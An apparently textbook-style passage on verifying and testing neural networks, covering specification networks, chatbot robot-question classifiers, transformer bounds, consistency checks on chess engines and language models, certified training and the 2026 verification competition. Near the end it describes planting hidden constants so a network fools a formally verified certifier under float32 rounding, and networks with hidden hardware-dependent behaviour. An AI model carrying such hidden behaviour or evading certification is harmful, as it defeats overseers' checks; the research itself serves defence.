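Grouping similar classes is more general. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) sorts most of the 1,000 classes into 161 groups of classes that an untrained person could reasonably confuse, with an average of 6.7 classes per group. A rule could allow confusion only within a group. For a class in a group of seven, this rule forbids 993 answers, compared with 999 if only the correct class were allowed, so the verifier saves few comparisons. But the six wrong answers it allows probably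 have the smallest margins, so allowing them makes the rule much easier to satisfy.

Peychev and colleagues used the groups in a program that graded the errors of 962 models. The program checks for the mildest explanation first, such as a missing label or a confusion within a group, and counts an error as severe only if no explanation fits. The share of severe errors fell as accuracy rose, and it was lower for models trained on more data, even at equal accuracy. Vasudevan and colleagues found no statistical evidence that stronger models fix major mistakes first, but they graded far fewer models. The program's "severe" category also differs from the "major" category assigned by people, since a person may find an error absurd even when one of the program's explanations fits it.

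The groups can't capture everything people consider when judging severity. Vasudevan and colleagues graded each answer together with its image. A confusion that is excusable in a blurred photograph can be absurd in a clear one. A rule based only on classes therefore needs perturbation sets around images that people find easy.

### Using a second network to stand for a concept

Xie and colleagues avoid writing a formula for a stop sign by training a second network, g, to recognise one. They call g a specification network. If f is the network that controls the car, the rule becomes:

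if g(x) = "stop sign", then f(x) = "decelerate"

The verifier gives both networks the same image and searches for an image where g reports a stop sign but f does not slow down. This resembles the earlier method for comparing two loan applicants, except that the two networks have different weights. Xie and colleagues implemented it by extending the verifier Marabou.

In Xie and colleagues' experiments, f was a classifier instead of a driving system, and the rule required it to name a class whenever g detected that class. The networks were tiny. For traffic signs, f had 36 hidden neurons, g had 15, and the images measured 16 × 16 pixels. They proved the rule for all ten types of sign they tried, each with five separately trained pairs of networks. For handwritten digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every case except one, which timed out after 30 minutes.

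They think the low resolution explains the success with traffic signs. Another possible explanation is that g never reports a stop sign, which would make the rule true for any f, including one that never brakes. A proof should therefore come with g's detection rate on real signs, so that readers can check for this before relying on the proof.

The method is also circular, because g is a trained network with errors of its own, and the rule treats its output as correct. If g misses a stop sign, f may drive past it without breaking the rule, so the proof can succeed despite the error. If g detects a stop sign in random noise, the rule requires f to brake.

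Suppose g detects 98% of the stop signs in a large set of road photographs. If a proof shows that the rule holds for every image, f must brake for at least those 98%. But running f on the same photographs would measure its performance without a proof. The proof is useful for images outside the test, and only if there is good reason to trust g more than f there.

Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data, preferably with a different architecture, and suggest that regulators could supply such networks. This makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out, since images altered to fool one network sometimes fool a separately trained one too. appliedAI's *Neuro Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, a commentary on the method, adds that the reference networks are themselves hard to define, train and verify.

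### Declining to answer

People shown random noise and asked which traffic sign it is would say that it isn't one, but most classifiers have to choose a class. Nearly 1,900 of the images that Volkov and colleagues relabelled show nothing from ImageNet's list of classes, so every available answer is wrong. Volkov and colleagues leave these images out of their accuracy figures, and Kisel and colleagues count any answer to them as correct, so a model gains nothing in either score by declining to answer.

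One way to require it is to add an output for "none of these" and demand that answer throughout a region N of meaningless inputs. Another is to limit the model's confidence there:

for all x in N: conf(x) ≤ κ

A verifier can check this without calculating probabilities. As explained in the section on similar cases, the top probability is at most Sig(g), where g here is the gap between the two highest scores. It is therefore enough to prove that g never exceeds log(κ / (1 − κ)), which is about 0.41 for κ = 0.6.

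A network's confidence can rise even when its input stops making sense. The toy network from the background section gives the input (0, 1) scores of 8 and 6, for a confidence of 0.88. If a faulty sensor reports (0, 5), where 1 is the highest possible value, the scores become 40 and 30 and the confidence rises above 0.9999. For measured quantities, a line of ordinary code can prevent this by rejecting values outside the physical range before they reach the network.

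For images, defining N is as difficult as defining a stop sign. Xie and colleagues tested a related rule that uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, which usually works well for familiar images and badly for unfamiliar ones. Their rule requires the classifier to be confident whenever the autoencoder's error is small. Every classifier they tested violated it, but the counterexamples they show for digits resemble real digits. When they removed the autoencoder from the rule, the counterexamples were often random noise, which is much less useful to a developer.

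The reverse rule would require low confidence whenever the autoencoder's error is large. It has the same circularity as the stop-sign rule. If the autoencoder reproduces a noise image well, the rule allows the classifier to be confident about it, and if the autoencoder reproduces a rare but genuine sign badly, the rule requires low confidence. A classifier that is never confident would also satisfy the reverse rule, so engineers need to combine the rule with one that requires confident, correct answers on images that people recognise easily.

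## Testing consistency in language models and other large systems

People recognise "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" as the same question, so a specification for a chatbot should require it to treat them alike. But the two sentences share only the word "a", so a limit on changes in wording that is loose enough to cover both would also admit countless sentences about something else.

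Very small edits can also change the meaning. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) leave negation out of their medical data because changing "pain when straightening knee" to "no pain when straightening knee" puts the correct label in doubt. They also cite earlier work in which replacing "good" with "best" could change whether one sentence follows from another. Even where synonyms preserve the meaning, there are too many combinations to test one by one. A 20-word sentence with four synonyms for each word has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion.

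### Drawing a box around rewordings

Casadio and colleagues chose two tasks where failing to recognise a reworded query could do harm. In the first, a classifier has to recognise when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human, because proposed laws would require an honest answer. The data are 6,800 variations on "Are you a robot?" and similar-looking queries. The 680 ambiguous ones count as robot questions as a precaution. In the second task, the classifier separates 1,417 medical queries from 1,500 others so that a chatbot can avoid giving medical advice.

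Their method has five steps:

1. Reword each sentence automatically. Simple rules add typing errors ("Are you a robt?") or change words ("Can u tell me if you is a chatbot?"), and a language model rephrases the whole sentence.
2. Pass every version through an embedding network, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings should get similar lists.
3. Draw a box around the original and its rewordings, from the lowest to the highest value of each number.
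4. Train a small classifier on the lists, including points from inside the boxes that are likely to mislead it.
5. Ask a verifier whether the classifier gives the same class throughout each box.

The classifier has only about 10,000 parameters, so exact verification is feasible. safeNLP, a benchmark built this way, was still part of the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe.

The weak point is the box. Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, and three versions of the robot question have the embeddings (0.2, 0.3), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.7). The box then runs from 0.2 to 0.6 in the first number and from 0.3 to 0.7 in the second. Suppose also that the classifier reports a robot question when this margin is positive:

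m = x₂ − x₁ + 0.15

All three versions have a margin of 0.25, but the margin at the corner (0.6, 0.3) is −0.15, so the verifier returns a counterexample. It may be that no sentence has that embedding, in which case the failure doesn't affect any user. The three points lie on a sloping line, so a box turned by 45 degrees could enclose them much more closely and exclude the corner. Casadio and colleagues rotate their boxes for this reason.

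A box can also contain sentences with a different meaning. When asked to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", the language model Vicuna produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which doesn't ask whether the chatbot is human. If that sentence has the embedding (0.5, 0.4), it lies inside the unrotated box, and any classifier verified on that box must misclassify it. A genuine rewording at (0.7, 0.8) lies outside both boxes, so the proof doesn't cover it.

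Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between regions of numbers and meanings the embedding gap. They recommend reporting how many new rewordings and how many sentences of the wrong class fall inside the boxes, alongside the share of boxes proved. A tiny cube around one sentence is easy to verify but contains almost no other sentences. In their experiments, boxes drawn around actual rewordings did better on both counts because of both their size and their shape.

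The proof also doesn't cover the embedding network, which is far larger than the classifier. It doesn't cover the chatbot's reply either, so a system could recognise every robot question and still answer dishonestly.

### How far proofs for transformers reach

Language models are transformers, networks in which each word's representation draws on those of other words through a step called attention. Attention scores each of those words, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and takes the weighted average of values computed from the words. Changing one word can alter the scores and the values at once, so a verifier has to bound products and exponentials as well as ReLUs.

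A small case shows how precision gets lost. Three words supply the values 2, 1 and 0, and each score can lie anywhere from 0 to log 2, which makes e^score lie between 1 and 2. Taken separately, each weight can be as low as 1/5, which gives a lower bound of 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.6 on the average. But the weights must add up to 1, so they can't all be that low together. The true minimum has the first two words at their lowest scores and the third at its highest:

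(2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 2) / (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.75

In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) prove that the exact optimum lies at a corner like this one, where every score takes its lowest or highest value. There are 2ⁿ corners for n words, but after sorting the values, a program only needs to compare a number of corners proportional to n. They also prove that no tighter bound is possible from the score ranges alone. The method raised certified rates on small image classifiers that use attention, which are much simpler than chatbots.

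The first verification method for transformers, by its own account, came from *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020). The survey by Casadio and colleagues lists the approximate sizes of the text models that later methods handled:

| Method | Largest models (parameters) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verifier on embedded sentences | 10 thousand | Proof, for the classifier only |
| Interval bounds on word changes | 100 thousand | Proof |
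| Linear bounds or zonotopes for transformers | 1 million | Proof |
| Voting over randomly altered text | 1 billion | Statistical certificate |

*Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes in a framework for certifying the fairness of text classifiers. A zonotope is a set of values that, unlike plain intervals, represents how different neurons depend on the same uncertain inputs.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related technique to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, to try to certify that the most likely next token (a word or part of one) stays the same. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, too many to bound directly, so the method computes detailed bounds for only a smaller set. With changes of up to 0.002 to the embedding and a safety factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of 50 samples, but some certificates were wrong. Raising the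 factor to 2 eliminated the known errors and lowered the certified share to 40%. The method is useful progress in scale, but the choice of factor is based on testing, so these certificates are weaker than the proofs in earlier sections.

Requiring a fixed next token is also an awkward way to state what people want. To guarantee a 100-token answer, a verifier would have to certify each token in turn, given the ones before it. People would accept many differently worded answers, so a model can fail this requirement without making a mistake.

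Another approach is to change the model until a solver can handle it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes the part of GPT-2 that performs a particular task and replaces its attention with small programs. On a declared set of inputs, the programs must exactly match the attention they replace in the respects being compared. The resulting proof applies to that task and those inputs, and provides little information about the rest of GPT-2's behaviour.

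In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) work on one layer at a time because, they report, verifiers don't yet scale to the full model. They check whether a simpler network, trained to make a layer's activity readable to people, matches that layer by subtracting one output from the other and bounding the difference, much as a fairness verifier compares two copies of a loan model. At each layer, they build a new set from the values that sampled rewordings produce there, rather than carrying the set of possible rewordings through all the earlier layers. The separate results therefore don't combine into a proof about the whole model.

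In their recent tests, replacing one content word with a dictionary synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases. GPT-2 is old, so this figure can't be used as an estimate for current models. Some of the changes may be legitimate, since a synonym can alter the meaning or call for a different continuation.

### Voting over altered sentences

Randomized smoothing, the voting method described earlier for images, also works on larger models. For text, it randomly changes words instead of pixels. One simple scheme gives a classifier only five randomly chosen words from a 50-word review, repeats this many times, and takes a majority vote of the results.

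If somebody changes one word of the review, only the samples that include it can vote differently, which is 10% of them. Changing two words affects at most:

1 − (45 × 44) / (50 × 49) ≈ 19%

If at least 75% of the votes are for "positive", at least 55% still are after any two replacements, so the decision provably stays the same. Three replacements could affect about 28% of the votes and overturn the majority.

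This certificate covers every possible pair of replacements, including one that changes "excellent" to "terrible". If those two words determine whether the review is favourable, the certificate guarantees a wrong answer for one version, as happened with the handwritten digits that people relabelled. Many text methods avoid this by allowing only listed synonyms, so they depend on the quality of the list.

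The confidence level also matters. In the survey by Casadio and colleagues, the method for the largest models allows a 5% chance of a wrong certificate per input, compared with the 0.1% that Cohen and colleagues allowed for images.

### Checks that need no right answer

Current language models are beyond all these proofs, and for many of the questions people put to them, nobody has the right answer to compare with. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose comparing a model's answers with one another. Their general rule for a model f is:

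for all x₁, …, xₙ: if P(x₁, …, xₙ), then Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

A person can check whether the relation P holds between questions. If it does, the right answers must satisfy the relation Q. For example, a team has to get through the group stage to win the World Cup, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 tournament must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A lower figure would show, even before the first match, that at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

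Software engineers call this kind of consistency check metamorphic testing. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can still check that a program returns the same value for 1.2 and π − 1.2. The fairness and monotonicity rules in the section on similar cases also relate a model's outputs on pairs of inputs, but a verifier covers every pair, while a consistency check covers only a sample.

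### Chess positions that should have equal value

Chess programs play far better than people, so no person can reliably grade their evaluations. The rules of the game still determine that some positions must have equal value. Fluri and colleagues used four such rules to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program:

- **Board transformations:** without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
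- **Position mirroring:** exchanging White's and Black's positions gives an equivalent game.
- **Forced moves:** playing the only legal move can't change the expected result.
- **Recommended moves:** playing the program's own best move should leave its evaluation nearly unchanged.

Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The table gives the share of positions where two evaluations that should match differed by more than the stated amount.

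| Check | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

These rates describe a 2023 version of the program and aren't directly comparable with each other. The board-transformation check used random positions without pawns, which are rare in serious games, and counted the largest difference across seven transformed boards. The other checks used positions from a database of real games and made one comparison each.

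The last rule also differs from the others because it relies on the program's own choice of move. In one position, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but 0% after the move it recommended. Fluri and colleagues conclude that one of the evaluations must be very wrong. The first evaluation could have been right if Black had a better move, in which case the mistake was the recommendation. They also call the move a blunder, so the check found a real fault either way.

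More computation reduced failures, but slowly. When Leela examined eight times as many continuations per position, failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. If that trend continued, a hundredfold reduction would take about 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

A genetic algorithm found up to nine times as many failures as random search by repeatedly altering positions and keeping those with the largest inconsistencies.

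### Forecasts, bets and bail

Fluri and colleagues tested the language models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in 2023 and found similar faults. In one check, they asked the models to forecast the men's or women's record in a sport for successive years. The record time for the 100 metres, for example, can only fall or stay the same, but the models' forecasts sometimes rose again. In another, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether defendants should get bail, and in some cases it granted bail only after they added a crime to the defendant's criminal record.

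A forecast in which a record time gets slower must contain an error, because that is impossible by definition. The bail rule, that a worse criminal record should never help a defendant when everything else is equal, is a moral and legal judgement. Nearly everyone would accept it, but breaking it proves an error only to people who do.

Some inconsistencies matter more than others, and a natural way to measure them in forecasts is by the risk-free profit, which economists call arbitrage, that they would allow someone to make. Suppose a model gives event A a probability of 0.6 and "not A" a probability of 0.6 as well. A bettor who trusted these figures would pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if A happens, and 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if A doesn't happen. Somebody who sells the bettor both tickets collects £1.20 and pays out exactly £1, for a certain profit of 20 pence. Paleka and others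 have based a measure of forecasters' inconsistency on arbitrage.

The size of the profit depends on the form of the bet. A common way to score a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Whether or not A happens, this model scores:

log 0.6 + log 0.4 ≈ −1.427

A rival who gives both A and "not A" a probability of 0.5 scores 2 log 0.5 ≈ −1.386, which is higher by 0.041 in either case. For general forecasts a for A and b for "not A", the largest advantage that a consistent rival can guarantee is:

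−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The logarithmic advantage is zero when a + b = 1 and positive otherwise. Unlike the ticket profit, it depends on where on the probability scale the inconsistency occurs. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.4 sum to 0.9, as do forecasts of 0.01 and 0.89. The ticket profit is 10 pence for both pairs, but the logarithmic advantage is 0.010 for the first and 0.057 for the second. This greater sensitivity near zero seems right for rare events, where the difference between a 1% and an 11% chance of disaster can determine whether anybody prepares for it.

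### What a clean run of tests supports

When no failures turn up in n tests, the true failure rate can still be above zero. If the rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A run of 300 tests without a failure supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 1%. A bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 such tests, and a bound of one in a million requires 3 million.

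If some tests fail, the limit rises. With 1,000 tests, it is about 0.30% after no failures, 0.47% after one and 1.05% after five.

A smaller test could easily have missed the problem in the chess results. Leela's evaluations differed by more than 0.75 on about 0.02% of the transformed boards, so a test of 1,000 boards would have had an 82% chance of finding no difference that large. Mirroring produced no such difference in 400,000 positions, which puts an upper bound of about 0.00075% on the rate if the positions were independent.

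Tests are often not independent. Ten rewordings of 100 questions give 1,000 tests but may provide only about as much evidence as 100, because a model that handles one version well probably handles the others too. The GPT-2 work described above reports no wrong certificates in 450 checks, including those on a smaller model, after the safety factor was raised to 2. Those checks came from 150 samples, each tested at three sizes of change, so the rule supports a limit of about 2% at best. The real limit is higher because checks that produced no certificate couldn't reveal a wrong one.

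The limit also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. Suppose a company has a list of a million ways to ask for a refund, draws 1,000 at random, and gets the right decision every time. Up to 0.3% of the list, or about 3,000 wordings, could still fail, and a customer who tries many versions may find one. The test gives no limit on failures among wordings that aren't on the list.

A statistical certificate for a language model can have this same form. It specifies a distribution of prompts, such as random synonym swaps around a given question, and bounds the share of them that produce a bad answer. This is a weaker guarantee than a voting certificate, which covers every altered text in the set. A language model described as "certified" may have either kind, so readers should check which.

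### Writing checks for a language model

Four checks follow directly from the way people use language models:

| Check | What the tester changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The wording of the question | The answer's meaning |
| Answer order | The order of the options | The chosen option, wherever it appears |
| Swapped names | The name of the person described | The decision |
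| Model as judge | The order of two answers to compare | The preferred answer |

Invariance to answer order matters because developers often use one language model to grade another. If the grading model favors whichever answer comes first, its grades depend on the layout of the prompt.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even the same prompt can produce two different answers. Fluri and colleagues call this self-inconsistency, and a tester has to measure it before blaming a rewording. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time. Two runs of the identical prompt then disagree with probability:

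2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

If two runs of the same prompt disagree 18% of the time, and two rewordings of it also disagree 18% of the time, the wording has made no measurable difference. Taking the majority of five runs reduces the random disagreement to 1.7%, but the result then applies only to the five-run vote, and a user who asks once gets a single, noisier answer.

Each check also needs exceptions. Changing a name can legitimately change the answer if the name belongs to a public figure or reveals which language a letter should be in. Reordering the options breaks a question whose last option is "none of the above". Rewordings made by another language model can drift in meaning, as Vicuna's did. Fluri and colleagues avoid most of these problems by using rules with no exceptions, so every violation is a real error, but they find fewer errors this way. Looser rules flag more possible errors,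 which a person then has to review.

### From inconsistency to error rates

An inconsistency proves that at least one answer is wrong but doesn't show which. It also gives a minimum size for the error. When two chess evaluations that should be equal differ by 0.5, at least one is off by 0.25 or more. For yes-or-no questions, each inconsistent pair contains at least one wrong answer, so if 10% of non-overlapping pairs are inconsistent, at least 5% of the answers are wrong.

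Passing a consistency check does not show that a model is accurate. A forecaster that gives every event a probability of 0.5 is always consistent about A and "not A", but its forecasts are useless. A judge that always prefers the longer answer passes the order check even when that answer is worse. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might help detect lies, assuming that truthful answers are easier to keep consistent, but the checks would not catch a false story that is consistent.

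*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input* (2026) sets out the extra assumption needed to get from consistency to safety. Let R be the probability that a model's output stays the same when somebody alters the input, and V the probability that the altered input produces a harmful output. If the model never produces a harmful output on unaltered inputs, an altered input can produce one only by changing the output, so:

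V ≤ 1 − R

If the model produces harmful outputs on a share β of unaltered inputs, those outputs may persist when the inputs are altered, and the limit on the share of altered inputs with harmful outputs becomes 1 − R + β. A model with R = 0.98 and β = 0 produces harmful outputs on at most 2% of altered inputs. With β = 0.3, the limit is 32%, however carefully the tester measured R. Estimating β requires people to judge a sample of the original answers, which is the work that consistency checks were meant to avoid. When people can judge at least some answers, such as forecasts whose outcomes are now known, testers should report the error rate on those answers next to the inconsistency rate.

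## Limits of proof: accuracy, size, arithmetic and coverage

Consistency checks work on a model of any size because they only sample its answers. A proof covers every input in a set, but verifiers mostly finish on networks that are small or were trained with verification in mind. Training for verification makes a network less accurate. The proof also usually assumes exact arithmetic, which deployed networks do not use.

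### Training a network to be provable

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the correct class scores too low. Ordinary training uses the loss on the original examples, and adversarial training uses the loss on the worst altered versions an attack can find. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the loss over the whole perturbation set, which makes a later proof easier.

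The two-ReLU network that served to explain exact verification illustrates the difference. A common loss for a margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), which gives:

| Loss computed from | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original input | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| The worst input in the set | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Interval bounds over the set | −0.5 | 0.97 |

Certified training with interval bounds is meant to reduce the 0.97. One way is to remove the neuron that computes x₁ − x₂, which leaves m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5. Interval bounds then prove a margin of at least 0.5, but the network can no longer use the difference between its inputs, which it may need for other examples. This training weakens whatever loosens the bound, including useful features, so accuracy falls.

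Newer methods apply less of this pressure. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. SABR computes bounds only for small, selected parts of the perturbation set. TAPS combines interval bounds with attacks, which gives a closer estimate of the worst loss but not a valid upper bound. The final guarantee doesn't depend on that estimate, because a separate verifier checks the finished network. A third method, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss in the example would be 0.52.

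Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The verifier α,β-CROWN had a time limit of 1,000 seconds per image, with 10,000 test images for each network.

| Images and limit | Network | Accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Timeouts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
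| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

Ordinary training exceeds 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so provability lowers accuracy on unaltered images by more than 9 percentage points at 2/255 and by more than 37 at 8/255.

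The wide network at 2/255 seems less robust than the standard one, but the timeouts make this uncertain. If every unresolved image were robust, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network.

### Whether the loss of accuracy is inherent

Some loss of certified accuracy is unavoidable when classes lie close together. Suppose inputs of class A are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and inputs of class B evenly between 1 and 2. A threshold at 1 classifies everything correctly. But if each input can change by up to 0.1, inputs within 0.1 of the threshold can cross it, so certified accuracy can't exceed 90%, wherever the threshold is. A gap of more than 0.2 between the classes would eliminate this loss.

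Zhang and Sun applied this reasoning to real data in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024). The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, given that some inputs could belong to more than one class. They estimated that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 67.49%. The best published result at the time was 62.84%.

The standard network's 66.04% is already close to that estimated ceiling. It will exceed the ceiling if more than 145 of its 658 unresolved images turn out to be robust, though sampling error alone is almost one percentage point either way. The estimate also depends on assumptions about how images are distributed, which nobody knows exactly.

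Two other findings suggest that present methods are responsible for much of the loss. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that even the closest pair of CIFAR-10 images with different labels differed by about 0.21 of the brightness range in at least one pixel. Changes of up to 8/255 per pixel could make two images identical only if they were within 0.063 of each other, so a classifier could in principle be both correct and robust on all of these images. The result covers only the images in the dataset, and it doesn't show that anyone can train such a classifier or that it would work on new images.

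Bartoldson and colleagues put human accuracy at about 90% on images attacked at 8/255, while the best certified accuracy in the table at that limit is 35.49%. The attacks targeted a network, so an attack designed against people might lower the human figure, but it would have to lower it a great deal to explain the gap.

The convex relaxation barrier, which limits methods that enclose each ReLU separately, is not absolute either. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) that any continuous function can be approximated by a ReLU network for which even interval bounds are nearly exact. That network may be impractically large, and training may never find it. The difficulty seems to be more in finding accurate networks with tight bounds than in whether they exist.

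### What verifiers managed in 2026

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, runs every tool on hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer costs 150, and a timeout counts as zero. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each set of problems gets 100. Seven tools took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and 13 in 2026. The main track in 2026 had 24 sets and 3,373 queries:

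| Tool | Score | Queries solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |

Vibecheck was new, and its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques with a branch-and-bound solver that its developers call "maybe new". Finishing second with no recorded errors is striking for such a tool. However, the competition's problems aren't a neutral sample. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 sets, and one of Vibecheck's developers, who also helps organise the competition, proposed or co-proposed three more.

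The winner solved 94% of the queries, but many were easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting, solved 46%. The leading tools still fail on harder queries. Across the six certified networks above, 2,994 of 60,000 queries ran for 1,000 seconds without an answer, a total of almost 35 days of computing. The competition used 60 of these queries, chosen to include many slow ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 38.

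Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues object in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (2025) that verified models don't resemble the ones people use. They say the competition's networks have a few hundred to a few million parameters, while large language models have hundreds of billions.

The competition's vision transformers support the objection. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. They also use a simpler component in place of standard layer normalisation. At 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 selected queries within 100 seconds each. The selection excluded the easiest proofs and the images on which a strong attack succeeded.

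For a proof, the number of neurons that remain stable matters more than the number of parameters, as with the MNIST networks of Tjeng and colleagues. This helps explain how α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The queries range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Each neuron in VGG-16's first layer takes input from a 3 × 3 patch of the image, so one pixel affects nine positions in each of 64 filters, or 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The effect spreads in later layers, but many neurons remain stable. Ladner and colleagues don't give the size of the changes in the all-pixel queries, so the result doesn't show that VGG-16 is robust at the usual limits.

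A small network can be harder to verify than a large one. The traffic-sign networks have at most 1.8 million parameters, almost all of which can only be +1 or −1. No tool proved any of the 45 queries on these networks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 and left the other nine unresolved.

### Reusing earlier proofs

Engineers often run many similar queries on one network, such as whether its decision stays the same after a change to any small patch of an image. Das and colleagues study a way to share work between these queries. The verifier first proves that every set of values inside a box at a middle layer, called a template, leads to the right class. If a later query's values at that layer fit inside the template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

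For a network with L layers and a template after layer k, the speed-up is roughly:

1 / (1 + overhead − share of queries that fit × (L − k)/L)

The overhead is the time spent building and checking templates, as a fraction of the normal verification time. For a seven-layer network with a template after the second layer and an overhead of 5%, the verifier runs 1.6 times as fast if 60% of queries fit a template. If only 5% fit, it runs slightly slower than it would without templates.

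The share depends on the network and how it was trained. A template must include every neuron that is unstable in any query it covers. If different queries make different neurons unstable, the template has to include so many that its bounds become too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues' tool predicts when this will happen and leaves templates out in those cases. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the previous template method, a gain far too small to make verifying much larger networks feasible.

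### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

Most verifiers treat a network's values as exact real numbers, but computers round them. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps about seven significant decimal digits, so near one million it can represent only multiples of 0.0625. Suppose a program adds 1,000,000 to two class scores, 0.30 and 0.33, and then subtracts it. In exact arithmetic the scores would be unchanged, but in float32 both become 0.3125, and the difference between the classes is lost.

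Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, used this effect to defeat a certifier whose own code is formally verified. The certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant K, a limit on how fast the margin can change, and accepts an input x if, for every rival class:

margin at x > K · ε

It does this calculation in exact fractions, so its own arithmetic never rounds. Murray first searched for false certificates on ordinary MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks. He found 30 for each, but the changes had a Euclidean size of at most about 0.000002. He found none at the limits people normally use, such as 0.3 for MNIST.

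He then changed the MNIST network as an attacker might, adding a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and choosing output constants that cancel it. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 test images at 0.3. For 24 of these, the search found another image within the limit that the network classified differently when run in float32. Similar changes, with constants of three million and four million, produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. These are minimum counts, since the search can miss counterexamples.

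Rounding at these limits is probably a small risk for an engineer who trains a network honestly, but it is a greater risk for anyone who certifies a network from an untrusted supplier. *No Soundness in the Real World* presents networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the computer they run on, such as the order in which it adds numbers.

A larger K can't fix this. Rounding can move the output by a whole step between two inputs that are almost identical, so no limit on the rate of change holds. Murray instead adds a separate allowance E for the largest rounding error anywhere in the perturbation set:

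margin at x > K · ε + E

The new check rejected every false certificate he had found. The table shows the percentage of test images that are both certified and correctly classified. The last column uses a smaller E, based partly on measurements of the same network running at higher precision.

| Network | Ignoring rounding | With rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
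| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |

Accounting for rounding loses few results except on CIFAR-10, where the images are large relative to the permitted change. ERAN is the only other public tool Murray knows of that accounts for rounding in networks of this size. It kept 7.3% of its CIFAR-10 results, even though he counted its rounding errors leniently.

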